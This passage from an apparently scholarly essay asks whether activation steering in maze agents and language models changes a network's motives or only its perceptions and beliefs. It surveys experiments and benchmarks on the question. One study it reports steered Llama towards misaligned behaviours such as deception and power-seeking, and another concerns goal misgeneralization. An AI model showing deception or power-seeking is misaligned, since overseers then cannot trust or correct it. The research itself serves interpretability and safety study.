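2. The log-odds of c are then aβ + b, where β is the weight on c's direction and a and b are constants.
3. Adding m times the direction raises β by m, and so raises the log-odds by a·m whatever the prompt says.
4. A shift that is the same for every prompt is what a change in the prior would produce.

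Putting steering and examples together gives

log-odds of c = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples and b now stands for the unsteered prior log-odds. The constant γ sets how much the examples count, and α makes each further example count for less. Suppose that b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. With no examples and no steering, the model gives the persona's answer about 2% of the time. It needs 16 examples to reach 50%, because the square root of 16 is 4. If steering adds 2 to the log-odds, 4 examples are enough. Close to the balance point, a little more steering or a slightly longer prompt can change the behaviour abruptly.

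The formula fits the models' average behaviour closely. But "belief" here means only the probability of a concept, which Bigelow and colleagues take to equal the probability of an answer that matches it. The formula doesn't imply that the model favours any outcome.

Even so, the idea that steering shifts a prior would explain why one vector can work on many unrelated prompts, why steering can substitute for examples, and why behaviour can change suddenly. A "niceness vector" would raise the probability the model assigns to the speaker being nice, and the model would continue the text accordingly. As with the wedding vector, this could happen without the model having a corresponding motive.

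Andreas built a toy model that shows how this can happen. He generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten statements by a single simulated author. Some authors believed one set of propositions, some another, and some both. He trained a small network to predict the text without author labels. Partway through a document, a simple linear classifier could recover the type of author from the network's activations with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial activations to their average over documents by the first type of author, the network produced that author's propositions 89% of the time. Steering worked even though the simulated authors had only beliefs, not goals, and the network had only learned which statements go together.

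The Bayesian account has limits. Bigelow and colleagues considered only concepts that are either present or absent, and used only one method of making steering vectors. Steering usually worked at only one layer or a few, and had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) accepts the account where a concept lies along a straight direction, but reports that steering along the full shape of a representation moves the output smoothly from one distribution to another.

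The fourth step of the sceptic's argument has a bigger problem, which is that a change in preference would produce a constant shift in log-odds just as a change in the prior would. On the choice rule that Rawat and Rust describe, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" are the difference in value between the two answers, divided by σ. If steering made the persona's answer more valuable to the model by σ·a·m, the log-odds would rise by a·m, the same amount as in the Bayesian formula. So the Bayesian account can explain the results without a motive, but predicting them correctly doesn't rule one out.

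### Whether a shard theorist can accept the account

A shard theorist can accept most of this case. A latent concept becomes more probable in some contexts and influences what the model writes, so whatever computes it is a shard in the weak sense. A model in which different prompts bring out many different concepts also looks rather like Turner's picture of an agent with several goals that become active in different situations.

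The strong sense requires that something also pursues an outcome. The Bayesian formula has no term for outcomes, and it works just as well for concepts that nobody would call values. Bigelow and colleagues got similar results on a task that swapped the meanings of the labels "positive", "neutral" and "negative", and the model had to learn the new meanings from examples.

Some latent concepts, though, are about what somebody wants. Andreas discusses an experiment in which researchers told a model that a Professor Smith had answered the questions after careful thought, gave it some truthful examples, and said the aim was to answer truthfully. The share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. A prompt full of conspiracy theories brought it below 20%. Andreas interprets this as the model representing an author who wants to inform people and writing as that author would. On this reading,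 the desire belongs to the imitated author, and the model only has a belief about it. But if a model spends a long task acting as a character, making plans and getting round obstacles as that character would, its belief about which character it is playing also determines which goal it pursues. Steering that changes this belief could then also activate a motive.

There is a similar dispute about brains. Some neuroscientists hold that brains contain only predictions, so that a hungry rat presses a lever because it expects to press it and expects not to be hungry later. Yon and colleagues object that a single state can't both register that my hand is by my side and represent that I would like it to be on the mug, and that people with addictions can expect no reward from a drug and still feel compelled to take it. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* (Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld,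 2024) defends a reply on which certain predictions, called "first priors", take priority over others and function as desires. Even on that view, an ordinary prior isn't a desire, because a prediction functions as one only if it persists despite contrary evidence long enough for the agent to change the world to match it.

The priors in Bigelow and colleagues' experiments don't seem to be this stable. When they steered a model away from a persona, enough examples of the persona brought it back. Under the fourth test, that looks like a belief changing in response to evidence. A shard theorist could answer that context activates shards and the examples are part of the context, so they may have reactivated a value instead of correcting a belief. A fair test would need evidence that bears on the facts without also cueing the behaviour.

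The two accounts differ more clearly over where these influences come from. Bigelow and colleagues hold that a model learns its space of concepts during pretraining, when it learns to predict text, whereas shard theory traces the influences to the agent's history of reward. The accounts could make different predictions about a model that had been rewarded for a behaviour in situations where its training texts rarely contain it. If the model's tendency towards the behaviour varied with the rewards, and extended to new ways of reaching the same outcome, shard theory would explain something that the current Bayesian account does not.

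## Steering maze agents: changed pursuit or changed perception

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network that Turner's team steered. At each step, it receives a 64-by-64-pixel picture of the whole maze and gives probabilities for moving up, down, left or right, or staying put. The agent starts in the bottom left corner. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and the top right corner split at a square the team called the decision square.

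The layer that the team steered has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, for a total of 32,768. Each grid works as a coarse map of the picture, so an edit at this layer usually corresponds to a location in the maze. On the motive reading, such an edit makes the agent favour the cheese less, although it still registers that the cheese is there (changed pursuit). On the concept reading, the edit makes the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else or missing (changed perception).

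### The cheese vector

To make the cheese vector, the team ran the network on two pictures of a maze, both with the agent on its starting square. The pictures were identical except that only one showed the cheese. If A(s, cheese) stands for the layer's activations when the agent is on square s and the maze contains cheese, the vector is

v = A(start, cheese) − A(start, no cheese)

The team then subtracted v wherever the agent went, which changed the activations to

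A(s, cheese) − v

On the starting square, the steered activations are exactly A(start, no cheese). The later layers receive what they would if the cheese had been removed, so the agent's behaviour there is no evidence about its motives. The team defended the method against the charge of triviality by arguing that the agent's input image is different on every other square, so the terms need not cancel there.

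They cancel more often than this suggests, because the network computes each activation from one neighbourhood of the picture. By this layer, cheese in a corner can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in each channel, and cheese in the middle about 100. So v is zero outside a patch around the cheese. If the agent's current square and its starting square are both too far away for the agent to affect this patch, the subtraction again gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. Patches this large often overlap on a 16-by-16 grid, so experiments are still needed to show what the subtraction does in those cases. But even before any experiments, the method is much closer to hiding the cheese than to weakening a desire for it.

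Subtracting the vector cut the median probability of moving towards the cheese from 0.81 to 0.03 at the decision squares of 100 mazes. The agent became much more likely to head for the top right, while the probability of other moves, such as turning back, stayed about the same. Cheese-seeking rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. Both explanations predict this result, so it doesn't help decide between them.

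The team worried that the cheese vector might just be scrambling the network. As a control, they added random numbers about as large as the vector's entries, and the agent's moves became incoherent. An agent steered with the cheese vector still finds its way to the top right, so general damage doesn't explain its behavior. The agent is still as likely to be blind to the cheese as indifferent to it, because neither would stop it from getting around the maze.

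The team first supposed that the vector was a general motivation to get cheese, so adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more. Adding it did almost nothing. Grietzer suggested that the vector might instead affect whether the network registers cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would then stop the network from registering the cheese there, and adding it would have little effect because the network already registers that cheese.

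In the formula used above for the fork, the log-odds of taking the cheese path are w·p − 1, where p is the probability the agent assigns to cheese being there and w is the value it places on cheese. If p is 0.9 and the agent takes that path 81% of the time, w is about 2.7. Raising p to 1 would increase the 81% only to 85%, whereas doubling w would increase it to 98%. So the fact that adding the vector didn't increase cheese-seeking favours changed perception. This evidence isn't decisive, because a motive's strength could also have an upper limit, and because a sister network trained with cheese in a six-by-six block did seek cheese more in one maze when Turner added its vector.

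### Where the vector works

*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* reports that a cheese vector taken from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of where it was in the original. The vector from the maze called seed 0 had no effect in seed 3, where the cheese was somewhere else. It did work in seed 795, where the walls have a different layout and colour but the cheese is in the same position. If the vector changed a general desire for cheese, it ought to work wherever the cheese is.

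Grietzer's hypothesis predicted this, and I think it is the strongest evidence that the vector changes perception. A motive could explain it only if the network stored a separate value for cheese at each place. That is possible, since the agent does care more about cheese near the top right, but such a local desire would be hard to distinguish from a record of where the cheese is.

The team also compared the steered agent with an unsteered agent in the same maze without cheese. If the vector only hides the cheese, the two should behave identically. They did in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. The team concluded that hiding the cheese is an important approximation to what the vector does, but "not the whole story".

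The differences could come from the subtraction itself rather than from a motive. On squares where the terms don't cancel, it can take away too much or too little, leaving a pattern that matches neither cheese nor empty floor. Turner found something like this in a related network trained with cheese anywhere in a 14-by-14 block. After the subtraction, the agent weakly avoided the cheese, which an agent that merely couldn't see it would have no reason to do. Turner thought a smaller steering strength might suit that network better. The differences therefore count against pure blindness but give little support to changed pursuit.

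In the discussion of *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, one reader was "pretty sure" that the agent simply stops seeing the cheese. The reader pointed out that the same subtraction on the pixels would just remove the cheese from the picture. The subtraction should keep working at later layers for as long as the network is mainly decoding the picture. The layer where it stops working would then be where the agent has started to plan its moves.

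The team had already raised the possibility of local blindness. In replies to others in the discussion, it pointed to mazes where hiding the cheese and subtracting the vector had different effects, and it counted a change in where the agent thinks the cheese is as a change in motivation anyway. When asked about the choice of layer, Turner recalled that he had tried the cheese vector at every available layer and that only the chosen one gave good results, though he hadn't checked recently.

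If he remembered correctly, the reader's prediction failed. But it can't fail at the pixels, where subtraction paints over the cheese, and it is unlikely to fail soon after them, where each patch is smaller and the terms should cancel on more squares. The reader's proposal is good because a careful layer-by-layer test would locate the point at which information about the cheese turns into a decision about where to go. It would also be better evidence than a recollection.

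### The top-right vector

Grietzer had noticed that the agent is more strongly drawn to the top right when an open path reaches the corner. Turner used this to make a second vector. He added such a path to a maze without moving the cheese or the agent, then subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the edited one.

In the seed 0 maze, the unsteered agent tended to settle in a dead end on the right, well below the top-right corner, but with the vector added it went to the corner. The vector also raised the probability of taking the top-right path at the decision squares of the 100 test mazes, though it had no effect in at least one very small maze. In seed 0, the vector had a minor effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength. Five times full strength added little more, and twenty times made the agent's moves senseless.

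Turner called this a motivational vector. The paper's hypothesis is that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top right and that the vector raises it, which would be a change in pursuit. But as with the cheese vector, adding this vector on the starting square of the original maze gives exactly the activations for the edited maze, so the agent there is responding to a path that doesn't exist.

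A reader of Turner's results explained how a false path could produce the whole effect. Suppose the agent ranks destinations by

x + y + 10 if it finds cheese

where x is how far right a square is and y is how far up. In a small maze, the cheese might be at (7, 4), which scores 7 + 4 + 10 = 21, and the best square the agent can reach might be at (11, 8), which scores 19. It goes for the cheese. Now a vector makes it register an open path to the corner at (11, 11), which scores 22, and it goes for the corner. It still wants exactly what it wanted before.

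Subtracting the top-right vector doesn't make the agent avoid the top right, and Turner wrote that he wished he knew why. One reader suggested that these mazes had no path to the corner, so there was nothing to remove. Another replied that if the vector acted on a general attraction to the top right, which the network works out from the path, then subtracting it should still weaken that attraction. It doesn't, which suggests that the vector changes what the agent perceives rather than what it pursues.

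It also suggests that the two failed experiments failed for the same reason, which is that the team tried to add cheese to a maze that already had it and remove a path from a maze that already lacked one. The informative experiments would add the cheese vector in a maze without cheese and subtract the top-right vector in a maze with an open path. Both must succeed on the starting square by arithmetic, so again only the results on other squares would be informative.

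The top-right vector carries over between mazes more easily than the cheese vector, but its effects vary enough that this is weaker evidence of a general motive than it first appears. The vector from seed 0 sent the agent to the top-right corner in seed 2. In seed 28 it didn't quite get the agent there, and seemed to push it up and then right. When Turner added the vector from seed 1, one of the smallest mazes, in the much larger seed 60, the agent walked competently to the middle of the maze instead of the corner.

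Turner described this as strange, but the way the software pads small mazes explains it. The network always receives a picture of the same size, and small mazes are padded with walls on every side, so the top right corner of a tiny maze lies near the middle of the picture. A vector that marks an open path at that place in the picture would send the agent to the middle of the large maze, whereas one that meant "go to the top right" should have worked equally well in both mazes. The vector from seed 0 probably carries over so well because the corners of the larger mazes all lie in roughly the same part of the picture.

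Turner also found that he could subtract the cheese vector and add the top-right vector in the same run and get both effects. The team was surprised that the two changes didn't interfere. This result favours neither explanation. It would follow if the agent had two motives that experimenters could adjust separately, or if the changes edited different parts of the agent's picture of the maze, one removing the cheese and the other opening a path.

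### Channel 55 and the other cheese channels

The cheese vector changes many activations at once. To find which of them mattered, Grietzer checked the affected channels one by one and found channel 55, where activations are around 0.6 at the cheese and around −0.2 elsewhere. Setting the whole channel to zero made the agent seek cheese slightly but reliably less, with no other visible effect.

The team then clamped a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, about nine times its usual value at the cheese. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. When the team replaced all the negative values with −0.2, the effect was much the same, except that the real cheese became slightly less attractive. Clamping channel 88 had a similar effect, while channel 42 seemed to matter only in certain parts of the maze.

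Changing one activation out of 32,768 can change which place the agent pursues, but the agent seems to treat the false target as it treats cheese. It sometimes ignores the target, as it does cheese, and is harder to lure to places far from the route to the top right. This favours changed perception, because whatever determines how strongly cheese in a given place influences the agent still appears to be working normally, but with false information as its input.

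The team used such a high value because it worked better than a normal one, which doesn't fit so neatly. If the channel only encoded whether cheese was present, 0.6 should have been enough. The activation might also encode how strongly the cheese attracts the agent, or a weak signal in one channel might not override the other channels, which still show the cheese in its real place.

By looking at all 128 channels, the team found eleven, including channel 55, that visibly follow the cheese when it moves. To check what these channels tell the rest of the network, the team used a resampling test:

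1. Run the network on the maze of interest.
2. Run it on a different maze, with different walls, and record the eleven channels.
3. Run it on the first maze again, but replace the eleven channels with the recorded ones.
4. See whether the agent's choices change.

If the channels affect behaviour only by carrying the position of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the agent should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze. The table gives the results, with a control in which the team replaced eleven other channels chosen at random.

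| Channels replaced | Measure | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a different or random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese channels | How often the most likely action at the decision square changed (200 mazes) | 11% | 40% |
| Eleven cheese channels | Average change in action probabilities over all squares (30 mazes) | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | Average change in action probabilities over all squares (30 mazes) | 0.60% | 0.54% |

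The first row supports the team's hypothesis that the channels mostly carry the position of the cheese. The 11% suggests that they carry something else as well. The averages over all squares are less impressive, and Turner thought them somewhat weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were entirely right. Even with the cheese in the same place, replacing the cheese channels disturbed the agent more than replacing random ones. (The team may have picked channels that have an unusually large effect on behaviour in general, and an average over every square can hide a big change at the one fork that matters.)

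The resampling test is the best evidence on what these channels do. The agent's willingness to fetch the cheese depends on how many steps away it is, which depends on the walls. If the channels encoded an overall valuation of the cheese, that valuation would usually differ between two mazes with the cheese in the same place but different walls, and swapping the channels' activations between those mazes should change the agent's choices fairly often. The swap changed them in only 11% of cases. The channels therefore seem to encode where the cheese is, and the network must compute elsewhere whether to go to it.

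### How well retargeting works

To measure how easily they could send the agent to a given square, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of all the steps on the direct route and took the nth root, where n is the number of steps:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

This is a kind of average probability per step. They first took the cheese out of the mazes so that it wouldn't compete with the false target. Averaged over all the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the probability was 0.647 when they clamped channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they used all eleven channels at a lower strength.

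These figures are average probabilities per step, not success rates. An agent that takes each step of a ten-step route with probability 0.647 completes the route without a wrong move about 1.3% of the time, and one with 0.695 about 2.6% of the time. These percentages understate the control in one way, because an agent that hesitates or makes a detour may still arrive. The averages also combine easy squares with very hard ones. The average per step was about 0.9 on the route from the start to the top right corner, and below 0.3 for squares 25 steps off that route. When a reader asked for plain success rates in the largest mazes, a member of the team guessed about 50% for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right.

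Clamping made the agent more likely to reach the target than it was without steering, at every distance from the route. But moving the real cheese to the target square worked better than any of the edits. The paper infers that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits that the team didn't find. The same result would also be expected if the edits only partly imitated the sight of cheese. An edit that strengthened the agent's desire for a place could in principle have worked better than real cheese, but none did.

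If these edits all act on information about the maze, the network probably weighs cheese against corner later. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a 2023 study of the same network, examined the last convolutional layer and found many channels that each signal a move up, right, down or left. These channels signal the way to the cheese when it is in the top right block, but often signal the way to the top right when the cheese is elsewhere. The study's hypothesis is that parts of the network add weight to one route or the other, and that the agent follows the route with the larger total.

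A commenter called this "basically a shard theory picture", and the study's author agreed that shard theory fits it well. It is a better place to look for changed pursuit than channel 55. Suppose an experimenter found an edit that left the cheese channels alone and shifted the balance towards the corner, even across mazes where reaching the corner takes different moves. Hiding the cheese from the agent couldn't explain that effect. An edit that only strengthened the "go right" channels wouldn't be enough to show changed pursuit, because it would push the agent right whatever was there.

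### An agent with several things to collect

The maze network had only one kind of object to find. A master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, supervised by Jonathan Shock, extended the work to Heist, a game from the same collection. In Heist, the agent may need up to three keys to open matching locks before it can reach a gem. The blue key always comes first, then the green, then the red. The thesis used a smaller network than the maze team's, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen, and trained it for about 800 million steps until it mastered the game.

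The author first looked for channels that track particular objects, as channel 55 tracks cheese. As the agent walked up a T-shaped maze, the author recorded the activations at each step with the blue key, the green key, the red key and the gem placed in turn at the end of the arm. The same channels responded to all four. The average activations for the four objects rose and fell together during the walk, with correlations of 0.956 in the third convolutional layer and 0.931 in the fourth, but at a different level for each object. So the network seems to distinguish objects more by how active a channel is than by which channel is active.

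This suggested a very crude intervention, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The author tested it in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, where the agent could go straight to any object. Without steering, it still took the blue key first 93% of the time. The table shows the results of steering the fourth convolutional layer.

| Number added to every activation | Object the agent went for | Share of trials |
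|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| −5.8 | Red key | 52% |

At the extremes, the agent more often collected nothing, but it could still generally find its way around. Using the maze team's method to steer the agent towards or away from an object gave much less precise control.

This is the best evidence for changed pursuit in any of the maze experiments. The cheese vector is a pattern with a location, so it can delete an object at a certain place, but a uniform offset can't supply the green key's location. The objects were also shuffled within the arms, so a simple bias towards one part of the picture wouldn't explain the result. The agent must be using its own information about where the green key is to reach it.

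Even so, the offset might change what the agent perceives. The network tells objects apart by their level of activation, so raising every level might make the agent mistake the green key for the blue one. It would then still be pursuing what it took to be the blue key. One could test this by restoring the locks and checking whether the agent carries the green key to the blue door.

The thesis supports another explanation, that the offset distorts the network's representation of how far the game has progressed. At the start of an episode, large negative activations cover the parts of the maze where the agent still has something to do. Each time the agent collects an object, the activations around that object jump to near zero. In one channel, the average rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 at the end. Adding a positive number everywhere therefore makes the activations resemble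 those from later in the game, when the agent has already collected the blue key and the green one is next.

On this account, the agent keeps its plan but loses track of how far through it it is, which is closer to changed perception than to changed pursuit. This doesn't explain the red key, though. A negative offset should imitate an earlier stage of the game, and the author could only suggest that the signal might wrap around. In the second convolutional layer, a positive offset favoured the red key instead, and the agent took it in 75% of trials at +0.30. Steering towards the gem worked best in the first layer, where it peaked at 50%. The author found it hard to predict which offset would lead to which object, so changing the offset doesn't simply move the agent from one desire to the next.

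To test the negative regions directly, the author clamped the activations covering three of the four arms to zero. The agent could still walk anywhere, but it went to the remaining arm every time. When the author shuffled the objects between arms, the agent avoided the clamped arms whatever was in them, and clamping 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. So the clamped activations mark places, not kinds of object. Whether this counts as perception depends on what the mark means. Erasing it removes a belief if it means "there is something left to collect here", but the mark is closer to a value if it means "this place is worth visiting", as the author puts it. The experiment can't distinguish these two meanings, because in Heist a place is worth visiting only if there is something left to do there.

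The author also trained simple classifiers to predict the agent's current target object and the direction it should move from each layer's activations. In the third convolutional layer, the classifiers identified the object with 99.3% accuracy and the direction with 63.6%. In the second fully connected layer, later in the network, accuracy had fallen to 76.8% for the object and risen slightly to 67.3% for the direction. This supports the idea that the network selects a target before it computes the moves, and that the offset acts on the earlier stage. But a network could represent its current target without holding a separate value for each object, since a fixed order of collection and a record of progress would be enough to determine the target.

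The author warned against assuming that the offset works through the network's normal mechanism of choice. Raising the activations does change the target, and they do rise during a normal game, but only in particular places as the agent collects particular objects. Adding 4.8 everywhere puts the network in a state that no real game would produce, and that state may happen to send the agent to the green key through a mechanism the network never otherwise uses. The author thought the clamping experiments were better evidence because these activations are often zero in normal play. Most of the results come from one saved version of one small network, so the details may not carry over to others.

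The same warning applies to channel 55, where the team's value of +5.5 is far above anything that real cheese produces. The resampling test is safer because every value it puts into the cheese channels comes from the network's own response to a real maze, although combining those values with the other 117 channels is still artificial. Resampling is thus the mildest intervention, and it also shows most clearly that the cheese channels carry a location.

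## Steering features that are not motives

How strongly a steering success supports the existence of a motive depends on how often steering works on features that nobody would call motives, such as a topic of conversation, the location of a landmark or the order of two nouns. If steering nearly always works on these, its success with love or niceness is little evidence that those are motives.

### Weddings, dragons and the Eiffel Tower

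The oldest comparison is from 2023, when Turner and colleagues used the same procedure to steer GPT-2-XL with vectors that sound like motives and vectors that plainly aren't motives. They chose the layers and strengths by hand, and cherry-picked slightly by showing the best of three results. The model was small and often incoherent even without steering, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

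| Steering vector | Layer | Strength | Steered text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Love" minus "Hate" | 6 | 5 | Continues "I hate you because" with a compliment |
| "Anger" minus "Calm" | 20 | 10 | Continues "I think you're" with insults |
| "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly" | 20 | 4 | Brings weddings into a chat between friends |
| "Dragons live in Berkeley" minus "People live in Berkeley" | 15 | 4 | Explains a move to Berkeley, then asks for help with a dragon collection |
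| "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" minus "The Eiffel Tower is in France" | 24 | 10 | Sends visitors to the Vatican, Florence or New Orleans |

The procedure is the same for the first two vectors as for the other three. Someone who thinks the love vector increased the model's goodwill needs a reason to deny that the dragon vector gave it a wish to own dragons.

The Eiffel Tower vector looks like a loose edit to a belief. It seems to have brought up topics associated with Rome rather than changing one fact. None of the three published continuations explicitly places the tower in Rome, and the one about New Orleans goes on to mention the Roman Catholic Church.

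Another vector came from "I never talk about people getting hurt" minus "I talk about people getting hurt". The team added it while the model continued a story in which a rock flies towards a child. The steered model wrote that the rock "was never talked about", and then described a family in pain. A writer who wanted to avoid the subject would have moved on. The wedding vector produced a character who announces a plan to talk about weddings a lot. In both cases the model wrote about the behaviour in the prompt, which is easier to explain if the vector carries a concept than if it carries a motive.

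The team also measured how selective a simpler wedding vector was, using perplexity. For a text of n tokens this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(token))

where p(token) is the probability the model gives to each token in turn, so a lower perplexity means that the text surprises the model less. GPT-4 wrote one essay about the wedding industry and another about shipping, and the team computed the perplexity of each sentence with and without the vector. For comparison, they left the activations alone and put the word "weddings" in front of the sentence. The table gives the perplexity after each change divided by the perplexity before it.

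| Sentences about | Adding the vector | Adding the word |
|---|---|---|
| Weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| Shipping | 0.994 | 1.132 |

The vector made wedding sentences about 12% less surprising to the model and left shipping sentences almost unchanged. Adding the extra word to the prompt reduced surprise at the wedding sentences slightly less and made the shipping sentences 13% more surprising. So the vector doesn't simply act like an extra word, and it has little effect on unrelated text. Steering a topic thus showed the same kind of selectivity that Turner's second condition requires for steering a motive.

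Some steering attempts failed. After about an hour, the team still hadn't found a vector that made the model write in French. "Je m'appelle" minus "My name is" produced text that described an "appelle" as a mare and an "appell" as a donkey. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" didn't produce loving text, and a lower-case version of the anger vector had little effect, though it was similar in size to the original. The choice of prompts probably caused these failures. Turner had expected choosing them to be the hard part.

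Researchers now treat successes of this kind as routine. Before its main experiment, *Latent Introspection* (2026), a study of whether models can detect changes to their own activations, checked that a "cat" vector had captured its concept. The researchers made the vector by contrasting requests to talk about cats with requests to talk about anything. When they added it to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the model began to discuss cats unprompted.

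### How often arbitrary concepts can be steered

A handful of examples can't give a success rate. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, tested steering on 500 concepts from an automatically labelled list, most of which have nothing to do with motives. One of their examples is the Golden Gate Bridge. They used two layers in each of two versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. For each concept they built vectors from 144 example texts, chose the best steering strength on one set of instructions and tested it on another. A language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it followed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

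3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which also runs from 0 to 2, and is 0 if any of the three is 0. An answer about bridges that ignores the user's question therefore scores nothing.

They also tested how well each method detects the concept in text. The detection score is roughly the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above a text without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
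|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe, a simple trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model for the concept steered it best. The difference between averages, which is closest to Turner's method, detected concepts best but steered poorly. The probe was about as good at detection and even worse at steering. So a direction can work very well for detecting a concept without working well for steering the model's output.

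*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes more extreme cases. Some vectors detect a concept in text well, yet adding them reliably makes the model express it less, so naming them after what they detect would suggest the opposite of their effect. One example is a vector for "myopia" in Olmo 3 7B.

These results seem at first to support shard theory. If simple steering does badly on arbitrary concepts, we shouldn't expect just any vector to work as well as one that successfully steers a supposed motive.

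But poor results may come from the way researchers extract the vector. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used a benchmark of 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, academic experts and people who love a particular place. They asked Llama-3.1-8B what it made of statements such as "Life is what you make of it", and began half of the prompts with an instruction such as to personify someone afraid of marriage. Every prompt ended with the same four formatting tokens, and the researchers had to choose which token to read the activations from. They could steer about 75% of the fears using the first token, but only about a tenth using the third. For moods, the third token worked better, with a success rate of 99% against about 73% for the first.

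At each layer, Davarmanesh and colleagues instead chose the token that attended most to the instruction. With this and two other changes, they steered about 95% of the concepts, while earlier methods had steered fewer than half, so hundreds of concepts that had looked unsteerable could be steered with a better vector.

The more often steering works for concepts that are not motives, the less a success supports the claim that a vector acts on a motive. Suppose that vectors for real motives always work. If vectors for other concepts work half of the time, a success doubles the odds that a given vector acts on a motive. If they work 95% of the time, a success raises those odds by only about 5%.

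The vectors came from instructions to play a character, and few people would conclude from them that Llama is afraid of marriage. A shard theorist could still object that fears and moods are too much like motives to serve as controls, but this objection doesn't apply to the expert concepts. Each class has roughly 100 concepts and there were only about 26 failures in total, so even if every failure were an expert concept, about three quarters of that class would still be steerable.

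A comparison in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) is more favourable to shard theory. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and had GPT-4.1 score from 0 to 100 how strongly the answers showed each one.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception or power-seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
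| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering adjusts dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. If they are right, steering works best on the features that most resemble motives. That would be a difference between motive-like and other features, rather than just another steering success, so it could count as evidence for the motive reading.

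The pattern is less firm than it looks. When Bas and Novak varied the steering strength, stock characters and styles reached the highest scores, while personality traits peaked lower. They also steered only one layer, and the work on 512 concepts shows how much such a fixed choice can change which classes look steerable. The misalignment group includes hallucination, which is a failing rather than a motive, and steering beat prompting on it by more than 60 points. Steering also cut the average coherence score from about 88 to 49, so some of the high trait scores may come from answers that are little more than caricatures.

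### Random vectors and unrelated concepts

A control case is useful only if it's clear which explanation it tests. The table sets out the four kinds that matter most here.

| Control | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Would any disturbance of this size do the same? | Any meaningful vector might |
| Unrelated concept | Would any meaningful vector do the same? | A related concept might |
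| Competing target | Does the effect belong to this target or to something its rivals share? | The target may be a belief or a motive |
| Preference that training never rewarded | Does the effect need a learned motive at all? | Other preferences may still rest on motives |

Random vectors are the most common control. In GPT-2-XL, a random vector scaled to the size of the anger vector didn't noticeably change the kind of text the model wrote at a strength of 1. At a strength of 10, the text shifted, with one continuation using female pronouns for Shrek, but it stayed about as coherent as before. Across dozens of prompts, the anger vector generally changed the model's predictions less than a random vector did, so its effect on tone can't be due to size alone. The maze agent was less robust than GPT-2-XL, and random numbers made its moves incoherent.

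This control rules out mere disruption, but it is easy to pass, and the wedding vector passes it as easily as the anger vector does. In a space of n dimensions, a random vector typically has only about 1/√n of its length along any particular direction. GPT-2-XL's activations have 1,600 dimensions, so a random vector typically pushes the model towards or away from anger about a fortieth as hard as an equally large vector that points straight at anger.

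Vectors for unrelated concepts are a harder test because the network can process them as meaningful input. *A Mechanistic Audit of LLM Policy Decision-Making under Concept Injection*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, gave a language model invented policy scenarios and added vectors to its activations while it decided. Some vectors encoded ethical ideas relevant to policy, and others encoded irrelevant themes. The irrelevant vectors flipped decisions at least as often as the relevant ones, and the policy's framing affected the flip rate more than the concept's category did.

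Suppose that a fairness vector makes a model reject a tax cut it would otherwise have approved. If an irrelevant vector, used as a control, flips the decision just as often, the flip is no evidence that the model values fairness or that the fairness vector strengthened this value. Both vectors could flip the decision because it was close. If the model's log-odds of approving the tax cut are 0.2, any vector that lowers them by 0.3 reverses the decision, whatever it encodes. If the log-odds are 3, a shift of 0.3 does not reverse it. The closeness of the decision would also explain why the framing matters so much, because the framing helps determine how close the decision is.

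Other researchers already use steering to find out what a model's decisions depend on. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) does this for simulated trials, credit scores, college admissions and medical diagnoses, and often finds substantial bias where tests that only vary the input reveal little. Such a finding would be weaker evidence of bias if vectors for irrelevant concepts changed the same decisions equally often.

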